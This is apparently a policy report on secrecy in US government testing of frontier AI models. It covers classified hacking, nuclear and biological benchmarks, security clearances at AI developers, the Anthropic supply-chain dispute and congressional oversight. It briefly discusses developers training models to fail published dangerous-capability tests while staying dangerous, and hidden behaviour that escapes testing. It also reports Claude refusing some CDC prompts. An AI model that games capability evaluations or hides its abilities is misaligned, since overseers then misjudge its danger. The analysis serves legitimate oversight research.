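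The risk of training to the test is a good reason to keep the tasks confidential, but it doesn't require classification. Scale AI kept the questions in its chemistry benchmark private without having them classified. If that risk were the only concern, a German professor or an analyst at a campaign group could sign a nondisclosure agreement and inspect the tasks.

President Biden's administration also wanted classified hacking tests, but alongside civilian ones. In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden gave the NSA 120 days to develop the capability for "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' hacking abilities. He also told the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and models acting maliciously on their own.

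### Biology

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Scientists publish most of what they know about dangerous viruses, and a developer can hire experts to write hard questions about them and mark the answers. OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-4.5 were therefore much more extensive than its nuclear ones. OpenAI wrote some of the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. These covered five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Other questions tested laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments.

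Much of this material is sensitive without being classified. Clear instructions for fixing a failed attempt to grow a dangerous virus would help an attacker even if they were not classified. OpenAI withheld its most sensitive questions but published the scores, so readers could see where the model was strong without learning how to do anything dangerous. Before OpenAI added its safeguards, GPT-4.5 scored 59 percent on magnification (producing more of the agent) and zero on formulation (preparing it for use). With the safeguards, it scored zero at every stage because it refused to answer.

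OpenAI also used a published set of questions, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. On the biology questions, GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent with its safeguards, two earlier models scored 86 percent, and deep research scored 90 percent with access to the web. The scores were so close together that the test had become a poor guide to which model was more dangerous.

Governments have biological secrets, such as which groups have tried to obtain a pathogen and where defences are thin. Biden's memorandum also called for classified chemical and biological evaluations, but began with a roadmap and a pilot project. The roadmap had to cover how to keep others from mistaking the evaluations for weapons development. That risk is an argument against too much secrecy, because a country that secretly studies how well an AI model can design a pathogen will have trouble persuading other countries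 that the work is defensive.

### Which parts need to be secret

An evaluation includes a set of questions, a scoring method, a threshold, a result and a decision based on that result. Most reasons for secrecy apply more to the questions and answers than to the other parts.

Suppose the NSA gives a model 200 hacking tasks and counts how many it solves within ten attempts. The threshold is 120, the model solves 140, and the director designates it a covered frontier model.

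Publishing the scoring method would reveal very little. Outsiders would learn that the model had ten attempts at each task, which tools it used and whether its safeguards were on. OpenAI published details like these for its own hacking tests, including the standard set of hacking tools it gave the model. The exception is a marking guide with the correct answers, which needs the same protection as the questions.

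An adversary who knew that the threshold was 120 out of 200 couldn't do much with that number without the tasks. Neither could the public, who would need a description in words, such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help". Such a description wouldn't expose any particular flaw. It could help a developer stay just under the threshold, but a developer that submits several models and learns the outcomes can work out roughly where the threshold is anyway.

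Whether to classify the results is harder to judge. Detailed results can be as sensitive as the answers, particularly in nuclear testing. If the NNSA announced that a public model had answered question 14 correctly, anyone who knew the question could put it to the model and get an answer the government had confirmed. A total score doesn't have this problem, but it could show thieves which unreleased model is most worth stealing. That reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the model is on sale and defenders have had time to prepare, so it justifies delaying publication of the score for weeks or months, but not withholding it permanently.

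The designation is the hardest part to keep secret, because the developer's partners may learn that they are using a covered model. Publishing it carries some risk, since an outsider with a long list of models that did and didn't cross the threshold could run public tests on them and estimate where it is. But a rough idea of the threshold would do little harm, for the reasons above.

Nuclear officials already have rules for separating secret material from the rest. When it is important to tell the public as much as possible, they should put the Restricted Data in a classified addendum, according to the Code of Federal Regulations. They may not classify nuclear information to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. They also can't make new information Restricted Data if there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified. By contrast, the White House didn't say in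 Executive Order 14409 which parts of the benchmarking process have to be secret.

### The comparison with drugs and cars

Hickok contrasts the order with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can later examine. She argues that under the order, outside researchers can't know what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently.

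A Semafor column of August 2026 makes the same comparison and agrees that secrecy doesn't inspire confidence. But the columnist thinks the government has little to hide so far, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to make safe. He thinks private companies know more about AI safety than officials do, and that the real use of the tests is to give the government early warning of what is coming. Some of what it learns could be useful for attack or defence, and any government would want to keep that private.

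The column is right that the tests aren't a form of approval. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until regulators approve it, whereas a developer can release a model without taking the NSA's test. The comparison also fails when it comes to publishing the test questions. A carmaker that designs a car to pass a published crash test usually makes it safer in real crashes of that kind, but a developer that trains a model to fail published hacking tasks hasn't made it any less dangerous. Carmakers can cheat too. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it.

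But the column doesn't give a good reason for hiding the criteria. If the science is as immature as the columnist says, officials are likely to make mistakes in choosing tasks and setting the threshold, and outside experts could help find those mistakes. Flying became safer partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes. The head start is a reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and perhaps to delay some results. An adversary would gain much less from a general description of what the government considers dangerous.

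Hickok's comparison fits the choice of early partners better than it fits the test. A bank that is left out while its rivals get the model would reasonably want to know the criteria and whether officials applied them fairly. It could learn both without seeing any test questions.

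## Which company employees are let in, and on what terms?

AI developers get clearances for their staff mainly by selling to the government, since a facility clearance is usually based on a contract for classified work. The government can end this arrangement much faster than a company can enter it. Vetting for Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, but in early 2026 the company lost many of its government customers within a week.

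### How a developer comes to have cleared staff

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. In June of that year Anthropic described itself as the first AI company with frontier models on classified government networks, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. From March 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, used a national security version called Claude Gov. DCSA gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on Anthropic's later dispute with the department. At least a few of its most senior managers presumably held clearances too, as the rules require.

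On 14 July 2025 the defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (text in Intelligence Community News, *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*). Breaking Defense reported that the department had announced OpenAI's award a month earlier and would spend the full amounts only if it took up every option in the contracts. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year.

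The awards were for "agentic" systems, where a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Winning one didn't automatically put a company's model on a secret network. According to Harris and Cho, by 1 May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on its classified systems.

Developers also recruit former government officials. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at President Biden's National Security Council before becoming Anthropic's head of national security. He used that title when he submitted *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) to a Senate subcommittee. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security. Its members included Jill Hruby, who led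 the NNSA when it began testing Claude for nuclear knowledge.

Former officials know how the agencies work and whom to call, but they lose their access to classified information when they leave. Federal law permanently bars them from lobbying the government on a specific case they personally handled in office, but it generally doesn't stop them from advising their new employer on it in private.

None of the four companies appears to publish how many of its employees hold clearances. A total wouldn't reveal much without a breakdown by role, because it would count an engineer who installs software on a secret network the same as a researcher who studies dangerous behaviour in models. Outsiders don't know how many of these companies' safety staff can see how the government uses their models.

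### What OpenAI's agreement provides

OpenAI has described the role of its cleared staff in more detail than most companies have. On 27 February 2026 it agreed with the defence department to put its models on classified systems, and the next day it published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The announcement gives no contract value or staff numbers.

The models run only in the cloud, behind filters and monitoring tools that OpenAI controls. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the department use them, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". (Alignment researchers study whether a model does what its developers intend.) OpenAI doesn't define "in the loop", which could mean that the researchers approve sensitive uses in advance or only that they respond when the department reports a problem. It's also unclear whether they could stop a use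 they thought unsafe.

OpenAI relies on its cleared staff to help enforce three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract sets narrower limits. It lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", and it bans them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only contract rules out. People without a clearance, including most OpenAI employees, cannot check how the department applies these terms in a secret programme.

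OpenAI's staff should still see more than Anthropic's did. Anthropic couldn't see the defence department's prompts to Claude Gov. The system gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores either, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Its limits on use were therefore contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing.

The announcement doesn't cover what the cleared researchers may tell their uncleared colleagues. Under the general rules, a cleared researcher can't pass classified information to a manager who lacks a clearance or a need to know, even if the manager runs the company. The researcher can share unclassified lessons if the contract allows it, but an official may first have to confirm that lessons from classified work are safe to share.

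Suppose a cleared employee sees the model read a set of conflicting intelligence reports and invent a military unit that doesn't exist. The reports and the model's answer are classified. With permission, she might tell the training team that the model invents details when its sources conflict. The team could then write fictional reports and try to reproduce the mistake, much as Anthropic used artificial prompts to build its nuclear classifier. If the model handled the fictional reports correctly, she might know why but not be allowed to tell the team.

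This contract gives her no obvious reason to see the NSA's hacking benchmark. In an update on 2 March, OpenAI said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, wouldn't use its services without a new agreement.

### Colleagues who can't get a clearance

A developer can sponsor its American researchers but, with rare exceptions, not their foreign colleagues. The companies don't publish their employees' citizenship, so the size of the excluded group is uncertain. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

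That figure is higher than the share of foreign nationals because it includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. The share who can't get an ordinary clearance must therefore be lower than 70 percent, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much lower, and the figure for any one company could be quite different.

The guideline on foreign influence will be an obstacle for many eligible employees. Just Security also cites a survey by the research group MacroPolo, which found that 38 percent of authors at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China. Among AI researchers educated in China, 72 percent were working at American institutions. Some have become citizens, so their employers could sponsor them for clearances.

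Suppose a company has a team of 20 that tests models for dangerous abilities. Eight are foreign nationals, and the company sponsors two of the other twelve for security clearances so they can work on a classified contract. If the team's best expert on hidden behaviour in models is Canadian, those two can't show her a classified case that puzzles them, or discuss it with an uncleared American colleague.

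Export law divides staff differently. When an employer in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. Permanent residents usually don't count as foreign persons.

| Employee | Classified information | Export-controlled technology |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen with a clearance | Yes, with a need to know | Yes |
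| US citizen without a clearance | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No, apart from rare limited access | Usually yes |
| Foreign national on a work visa | No, apart from rare limited access | Depends on nationality and technology |

In June 2026 an export control led Anthropic to bar its foreign employees from using two of its own models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department told the company on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to them. The Congressional Research Service had contrasted this export control with the voluntary review. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers. The department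 lifted the restriction on 30 June.

Officials had earlier considered denying foreign employees at American laboratories any access to frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to reporting by The Information cited in Just Security.

Foreign employees can be shut out of a safety test even when nothing in it is classified. A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon may produce technical data covered by export controls, and the United States has a policy of denying arms export licences for Chinese nationals. A cautious employer may therefore keep its Chinese researchers out of such tests. The *Just Security* article recommends vetting people according to what they can access. Most employees would get only immigration status and sanctions checks, while the few who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained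 model) would face something close to a clearance investigation.

Trump's June memorandum on national security AI, NSPM-11, tells agencies to help "willing" companies with tasks including personnel vetting, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The *Just Security* article suggests that officials could withhold sensitive intelligence and send the company only a recommendation about each employee. That would protect sources, but an employee might lose her role without learning why. The clearance rules on giving reasons and hearing appeals wouldn't apply to the company.

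### Who depends on whom

Government testers can give a model hacking tasks without its developer's help, but they may misunderstand the results. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its suppliers to fix this. A tester who saw only the refusals could have concluded that the model lacked the knowledge, when its safeguards were blocking the answers.

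The defence department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Yet officials argued in court that they couldn't trust the company "to ensure the integrity of its models", while conceding that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If the department's own tests can't rule out hidden behaviour, it has to rely partly on what the developer tells it about training, whether that developer is Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

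Developers need more from the government than contract money. Anthropic estimated that the measures taken against it in 2026 could cut that year's revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect, far more than its $200 million award. Companies that sell to the military would drop Claude to protect their own contracts.

NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position. Agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. They must also ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that American forces depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum.

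The approval rule may conflict with OpenAI's February agreement, under which the company keeps full control of its safeguards and can update the classifiers that enforce its limits. If its cleared researchers found a misuse and wanted to block it, the department could regard the new block as degrading the system. Commanders have good reason not to want a supplier changing a tool during an operation, but a safety researcher who needs the customer's permission to add a safeguard has much less independence than the February announcement suggests.

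### How the government withdrew access

In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend security clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm, because Chris Krebs was an executive there. Krebs had been the first director of CISA and had refused to support Trump's false claim that the 2020 election was stolen. In a White House memorandum of 9 April, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump told agencies to revoke any clearance Krebs held. He also told them to suspend those of people at "entities associated with Krebs", including SentinelOne, pending a review of whether their clearances were in the national interest.

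The memorandum contains no accusation against anyone else at the firm, so the other employees lost access because of who their colleague was. Trump set no deadline for the review. On the same day, he suspended clearances at the University of Pennsylvania because of its association with Miles Taylor, another former official, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on that order. A university scientist can therefore lose access in the same way.

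SentinelOne said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025) that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later, telling staff that this was his fight and not the company's, SecurityWeek reported. Other cybersecurity companies mostly kept quiet, according to Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025). A firm with hundreds of cleared employees would have had much more to lose by speaking up.

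The dispute with Anthropic was about its contracts. In autumn 2025 the defence department wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

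On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. It's hard to see how Claude could be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The NNSA, which had worked with Anthropic on nuclear risks for two years, told its teams to pause work that used the company's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Neither Trump nor Hegseth ordered that Anthropic's facility clearance or its employees' clearances be revoked. That wasn't necessary to end their access, because a cleared engineer whose project stops no longer has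 a need to know.

Officials gave their main reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March, after both announcements were public. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote it, complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press and that its leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a software supplier. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. So even a question from a cleared employee about how the military is using a model may count against the company.

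Two courts have reached different results:

- In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. Under the procurement law they had used, a supply chain risk means the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic was one.
- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to work during an operation, and held that the government didn't have to show bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

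The appeals court also relied on earlier refusals by Claude, even though Anthropic had resolved them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The defence department can therefore still keep Anthropic's products out of its supply chain. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in October, arguing that developers won't adopt safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes could get them designated a supply chain risk, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

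The government continued to want Anthropic's best technology. On 4 March, two days after writing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos. The NSA was using the model by June, and NSPM-11 allows a waiver for it, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. A model this useful gives a company some protection that SentinelOne lacked, but only while no rival can match the model.

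### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Developers' staff know things about their models that outsiders can't easily learn. They have seen the training data, watched earlier versions fail and learned which instructions bring out a model's full ability. They can also fix the problems they find, which a university scientist with the same clearance usually couldn't. If the government kept them out, its testers would probably underestimate some models and misjudge others, and developers would keep selling models without knowing how they fail in some of their most dangerous uses.

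This is a strong argument for including them, but it doesn't follow that the government should rely on their judgement alone. Suppose officials ask a cleared researcher at a developer whether the threshold for a covered frontier model is too low. If they raise it, her employer's next model may avoid the 30-day review. She may own shares in the company, and its contract may be up for renewal. Her advice could still be right, but an official who knows less about models than she does will have trouble telling.

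A criminal law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. It doesn't generally cover contractors' staff, although procurement rules deal with some of their conflicts of interest. NSPM-11 also creates a reserve of leading experts from outside government to work on national security AI. If they join as temporary federal employees, the law will apply to them, and those who work for a developer may have to stay out of decisions about its models, which are the ones they know best.

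## How far can legislators take part?

Members of the US Congress don't need security clearances. The Constitution sets the qualifications for their office, and adding a clearance requirement would take a constitutional amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). By tradition, officials whose posts the Constitution creates count as trustworthy enough to see classified information. A new member of the House of Representatives with heavy debts and a brother in Moscow might never get a clearance at an AI company, but she becomes eligible for Top Secret material when she takes office.

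Since 1995 the House has required every representative who wants access to classified information to swear, once in each two-year Congress, not to disclose it without the House's authority. The Senate has no equivalent oath for its members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026).

But eligibility doesn't entitle a member to see any particular document. Most classified information comes from the executive branch, and members face several obstacles to seeing it.

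### From eligibility to access

Congress's own rules let the relevant congressional office decide who on its side needs to know a secret. The executive branch thinks the agency where the secret originated should decide, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The agency usually has the stronger position because it has the document. Congress can respond with a subpoena or a budget cut, but either needs the support of a committee chair or a majority, which most members don't have.

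Committee boundaries also limit how far legislators can take part. Executive Order 14409 divides the work on frontier models among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and different House committees oversee each of them. The Science Committee oversees NIST, and therefore CAISI, but not the NSA. Its members may know more than their colleagues about testing models and still have a weak claim to see the NSA's results.

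Suppose one of them asks the House intelligence committee, which does oversee the NSA. The chair decides after consulting the committee's senior member from the other party. The committee can refuse, brief her, or show her part or all of the file. It also decides whether she may bring a cleared aide or take notes, and it may limit her access if the executive branch asks. Under the House Armed Services Committee's more generous rule, any representative who asks should get access to its classified material. She might see more there if the NSA has given that committee anything about the test.

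The executive branch can also confine a secret to a few leaders. The law sometimes lets it report a covert operation only to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the two most senior members of each intelligence committee. By custom, it sometimes tells only the four committee leaders about other sensitive intelligence activities. Testing a commercial model isn't a covert operation, so that law wouldn't apply. But an official could argue that a test built on secret software flaws falls under the custom, because disclosing it might reveal the NSA's methods.

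A member who gets a Top Secret document has to read it in a secure place. The House keeps such material only in specially certified rooms, and senators may not store it or discuss it in their own offices. Notes on a classified document are usually classified as well, so they have to stay in the secure room too. These rules discourage busy members from reading much. By most accounts, few members read the full classified estimate of Iraq's weapons before voting on the war in 2002, although it was available to them.

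Members are also limited in how they can use what they learn. A member who thinks the NSA has set its hacking threshold too high can tell the NSA and colleagues who have also seen the number. She can't reveal it at a public hearing, so voters and outside experts can't judge whether she is right. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative business, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1972 after Senator Mike Gravel had read parts of the secret Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. But the ethics committees of both chambers can investigate leaks, and an agency that no longer trusts a member can tell her less.

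Officials have some reason to be careful about what they share with members. Nobody investigates members' finances or foreign contacts before they see secrets. Cleared staff must attend security briefings every year, whereas in April 2026 a House resolution was still only proposing regular counterintelligence training for certain members, according to the Congressional Record's *Classified Information*. Giving all 535 members a list of unpatched software flaws would be reckless, but a general description of the threshold would be much safer to share.

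### Aides and their clearances

Members rely on aides to read long documents and explain technical ones, and aides do need clearances. Executive agencies, most often the defence department, decide whether to grant them. ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023) describes a constitutional tension, since Congress is supposed to oversee the agencies that vet its staff. Congress has nevertheless kept the arrangement.

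| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared aides in a member's own office | Two at most | Two, plus a third for members of certain committees |
| SCI access for those aides | None | One aide per senator, under a 2021 change |
| Who decides which committee posts need a clearance | The committee chair | The committee chair |
| SCI access for committee staff | Possible | Possible |
| Interim clearances | None | None |

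A senator may also have a cleared system administrator and a cleared fellow or official on loan from the executive branch, and can ask the party leaders to waive the limits. The House's 435 voting members may have at most 870 cleared personal aides in total, none with SCI access. An aide who divides her time between a member and a committee counts as personal staff, so the rule still applies to her.

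The House limits date from the late 1970s, when the director of the CIA and the Speaker of the House agreed to change the number of cleared personal aides. POGO describes the agreement as part of a government-wide effort to reduce the number of people with clearances, but the executive branch's total later rose. Since then the House has mostly made its rules more formal. The House security office had no official manual in 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2011). Its current manual dates from 2017.

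The Senate has loosened its rules on staff clearances. In 2019 it had 284 staff with Top Secret clearances and SCI access, but only 37 of the 100 senators could call on one of them, because personal aides weren't eligible. Senator Chris Murphy wanted every senator to have such an aide. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Classified Access Opposed by McConnell Gets Renewed Senate Push* indicates that Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader, opposed the idea. In November 2021 his successor, Chuck Schumer, announced that each senator could choose one aide to apply for this clearance, according to First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021). The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance* (2021) reported that this was in addition to the existing allowance. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 account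 leaves out the change, but it draws on a Senate manual from 2020, so the omission doesn't mean that the Senate reversed it.

The House didn't follow. Even members of its intelligence committee had asked for personal aides with SCI access and failed to get them, according to First Branch Forecast.

These rules would matter a great deal if the NSA classified its benchmark results as SCI, which it might do because they show which secret flaws a model can find. A senator could send her one eligible aide to read them, but that aide probably spends most of the week on wars, spying and the defence budget. A representative couldn't send anyone from her own office. If the intelligence committee let her read the results herself, she would have to ask its staff whether ten attempts at each hacking task were enough to show a model's full ability. She wouldn't be allowed to ask her own AI adviser, even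 though the adviser might know the answer.

### What the order requires

Executive Order 14409 doesn't require any report to Congress, classified or public, and the White House text doesn't mention the GAO. Merve Hickok criticised both omissions in Tech Policy Press.

The order leaves Congress's existing powers in place. The GAO can examine most federal programmes when a committee asks, although intelligence agencies have sometimes resisted. The National Security Act also obliges agencies to keep the two intelligence committees informed of their intelligence activities. It's unclear whether testing a company's model at the company's request is an intelligence activity. If it is, those committees should hear about the tests, but the act wouldn't oblige the NSA to tell the rest of Congress.

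Congress often learns about a programme when an agency asks for money. The Congressional Research Service noted that this order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Members therefore had less chance to ask how the money would be spent. Some have since proposed bills that would require reports.

### Three letters to the White House

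In the meantime, several members wrote letters, which officials can ignore.

The first came on 13 May, three weeks before the order, when 35 representatives from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about Anthropic's Mythos (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They wanted a plan for handling the many software flaws that such models would find, and controlled access to the models for trusted defenders. They also wanted a process for spotting sudden jumps in ability in hacking, AI research, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including "a mechanism for timely congressional briefings". And they asked for rules on which findings officials should publish, share only with vetted defenders, or keep within government. Cairncross's office was to brief congressional staff within 30 days, by 12 June, and to reply in writing by 27 June.

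The order Trump signed on 2 June provided for a clearinghouse for software flaws and early access for trusted partners, much as the members had suggested. But it left out the congressional briefings, the rules on publication, and the tests for dangers other than hacking. It also did not mention CAISI, although the members had wanted CAISI to help with evaluation.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June after reading that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked both men to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd argued that openness helps the United States compete. CAISI had published evaluations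 showing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which gave American businesses a reason to avoid them. He set no deadline. CAISI went on testing models but still wasn't publishing its research in early November, so Budd had got at most one of the two things he had asked for.

On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Cairncross, Kratsios and the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, to complain about the export control that had made Anthropic switch off two models in June (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026). The government didn't disclose its security concern at the time, and it settled the matter privately with the company over 18 days. The senators thought that customers who couldn't predict such interruptions might turn to Chinese models.

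The senators asked nine questions. Several concern the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, and how a company can present evidence or appeal. The senators also asked whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how officials record the changes they tell a developer to make, including informally. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. That format would have let any aide or voter read the main answer, while cleared staff could also read the annex.

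The senators who signed the letter had access to classified information themselves. Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026) and therefore belongs to the Gang of Eight. Kirsten Gillibrand, who led the letter, sits on the intelligence and armed services committees (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their signatures don't show that officials had refused to brief them. A senator can't repeat an answer she hears in a classified briefing, so she may ask the same question in public to get an answer she can use.

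It is unclear whether officials replied privately to any of the three letters, since neither side has to publish a reply. The five senators would probably have found answers to some of their questions in the testing framework, but the White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, about a week after the senators' deadline. The senators were in the minority party, so they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own.

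### Closed-door briefings

Much of what Congress hears about AI in private isn't classified. At a public hearing on 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the full committee had already held roundtables, hearings and briefings with the leading AI laboratories (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He didn't describe any of them as classified.

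A company may want a closed meeting to protect trade secrets or to speak more frankly than it would on camera. Aides without clearances can attend such a meeting if the committee lets them, and members can usually talk about what they heard unless they have promised not to. At a classified briefing, everybody except the members needs a clearance, and nobody may discuss the classified information outside.

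In July 2023 defence and intelligence officials gave senators a classified briefing on AI. In September Senator Chuck Schumer invited Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and others to a forum that was closed to the press but not classified. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators couldn't question the guests aloud. The Senate could have allowed those questions and admitted the press without declassifying anything.

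Company briefings are a poor substitute for government briefings on the NSA's benchmark, because a developer may not know how its own model scored. The four witnesses who testified on 4 June couldn't speak for the government. They came from Google, the Frontier Model Forum, a software security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Ogles said his subcommittee would watch how CISA carried out its part of the order, especially whether it used early access to models to give practical advice to power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure. He can do this largely in public, because operators must be able to read the advice to use it.

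### State legislators

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, and states have written many of the rules that developers must follow. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against suspending state regulation of AI. But holding office does not entitle state legislators to see federal secrets. An order President Obama signed in 2010 lets governors see classified information without a background investigation. Legislators need a federal agency to sponsor them, and would normally get access to nothing above the Secret level.

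Josh Becker represents part of Silicon Valley in the California State Senate and chairs its select committee on technology innovation. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*, Becker (2026) described under penalty of perjury how federal secrecy affected his work. He signed the declaration on 30 August to support a lawsuit seeking the framework's release.

At the time, California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 813, which would set up a state commission to designate private bodies, such as nonprofits or groups of universities, to evaluate the risks of AI systems. For developers, certification would be voluntary, much like the federal review. Becker contrasted the origins of the federal review with those of the bill, for which California published every version, held open hearings and recorded the votes. When consumer advocates objected to a provision on legal liability, legislators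 removed it in public and the advocates withdrew their opposition.

Becker mainly complained that California's standards might overlap with the federal framework, including on cybersecurity. Legislators had to decide whether to copy the federal approach, add to it or depart from it, but "no member of the Legislature is permitted to read" the framework. They also faced possible claims that federal law overrides theirs, and the Justice Department had already intervened in a lawsuit over another state's AI law. Becker also couldn't tell constituents whether the government might again make a California company cut off its models with about ninety minutes' notice, as he said it had in June.

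He had voted for SB 813, and he relied on press reports and government statements for the federal side. His account of the legislature's own difficulties is more reliable. California could still pass its bill without seeing the framework, and a voluntary federal scheme may contain little that a state law could legally conflict with. The practical risk is that a developer takes two tests of the same hacking skills with different pass marks, because the people who wrote the state test couldn't read the federal rules.

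A security clearance probably wouldn't have solved Becker's problem. He wanted the framework rather than the benchmark, and officials could have sent the legislature any unclassified part of the framework in confidence, without clearing anyone.

Becker warned that ordinary records requests would take too long to inform the session's final votes, but said the framework would still be useful later, when the state implemented any new law. The plaintiff filed his declaration on 1 September, the day after the California constitution's deadline for the legislature to pass most bills.

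## What can academics and civil society find out?

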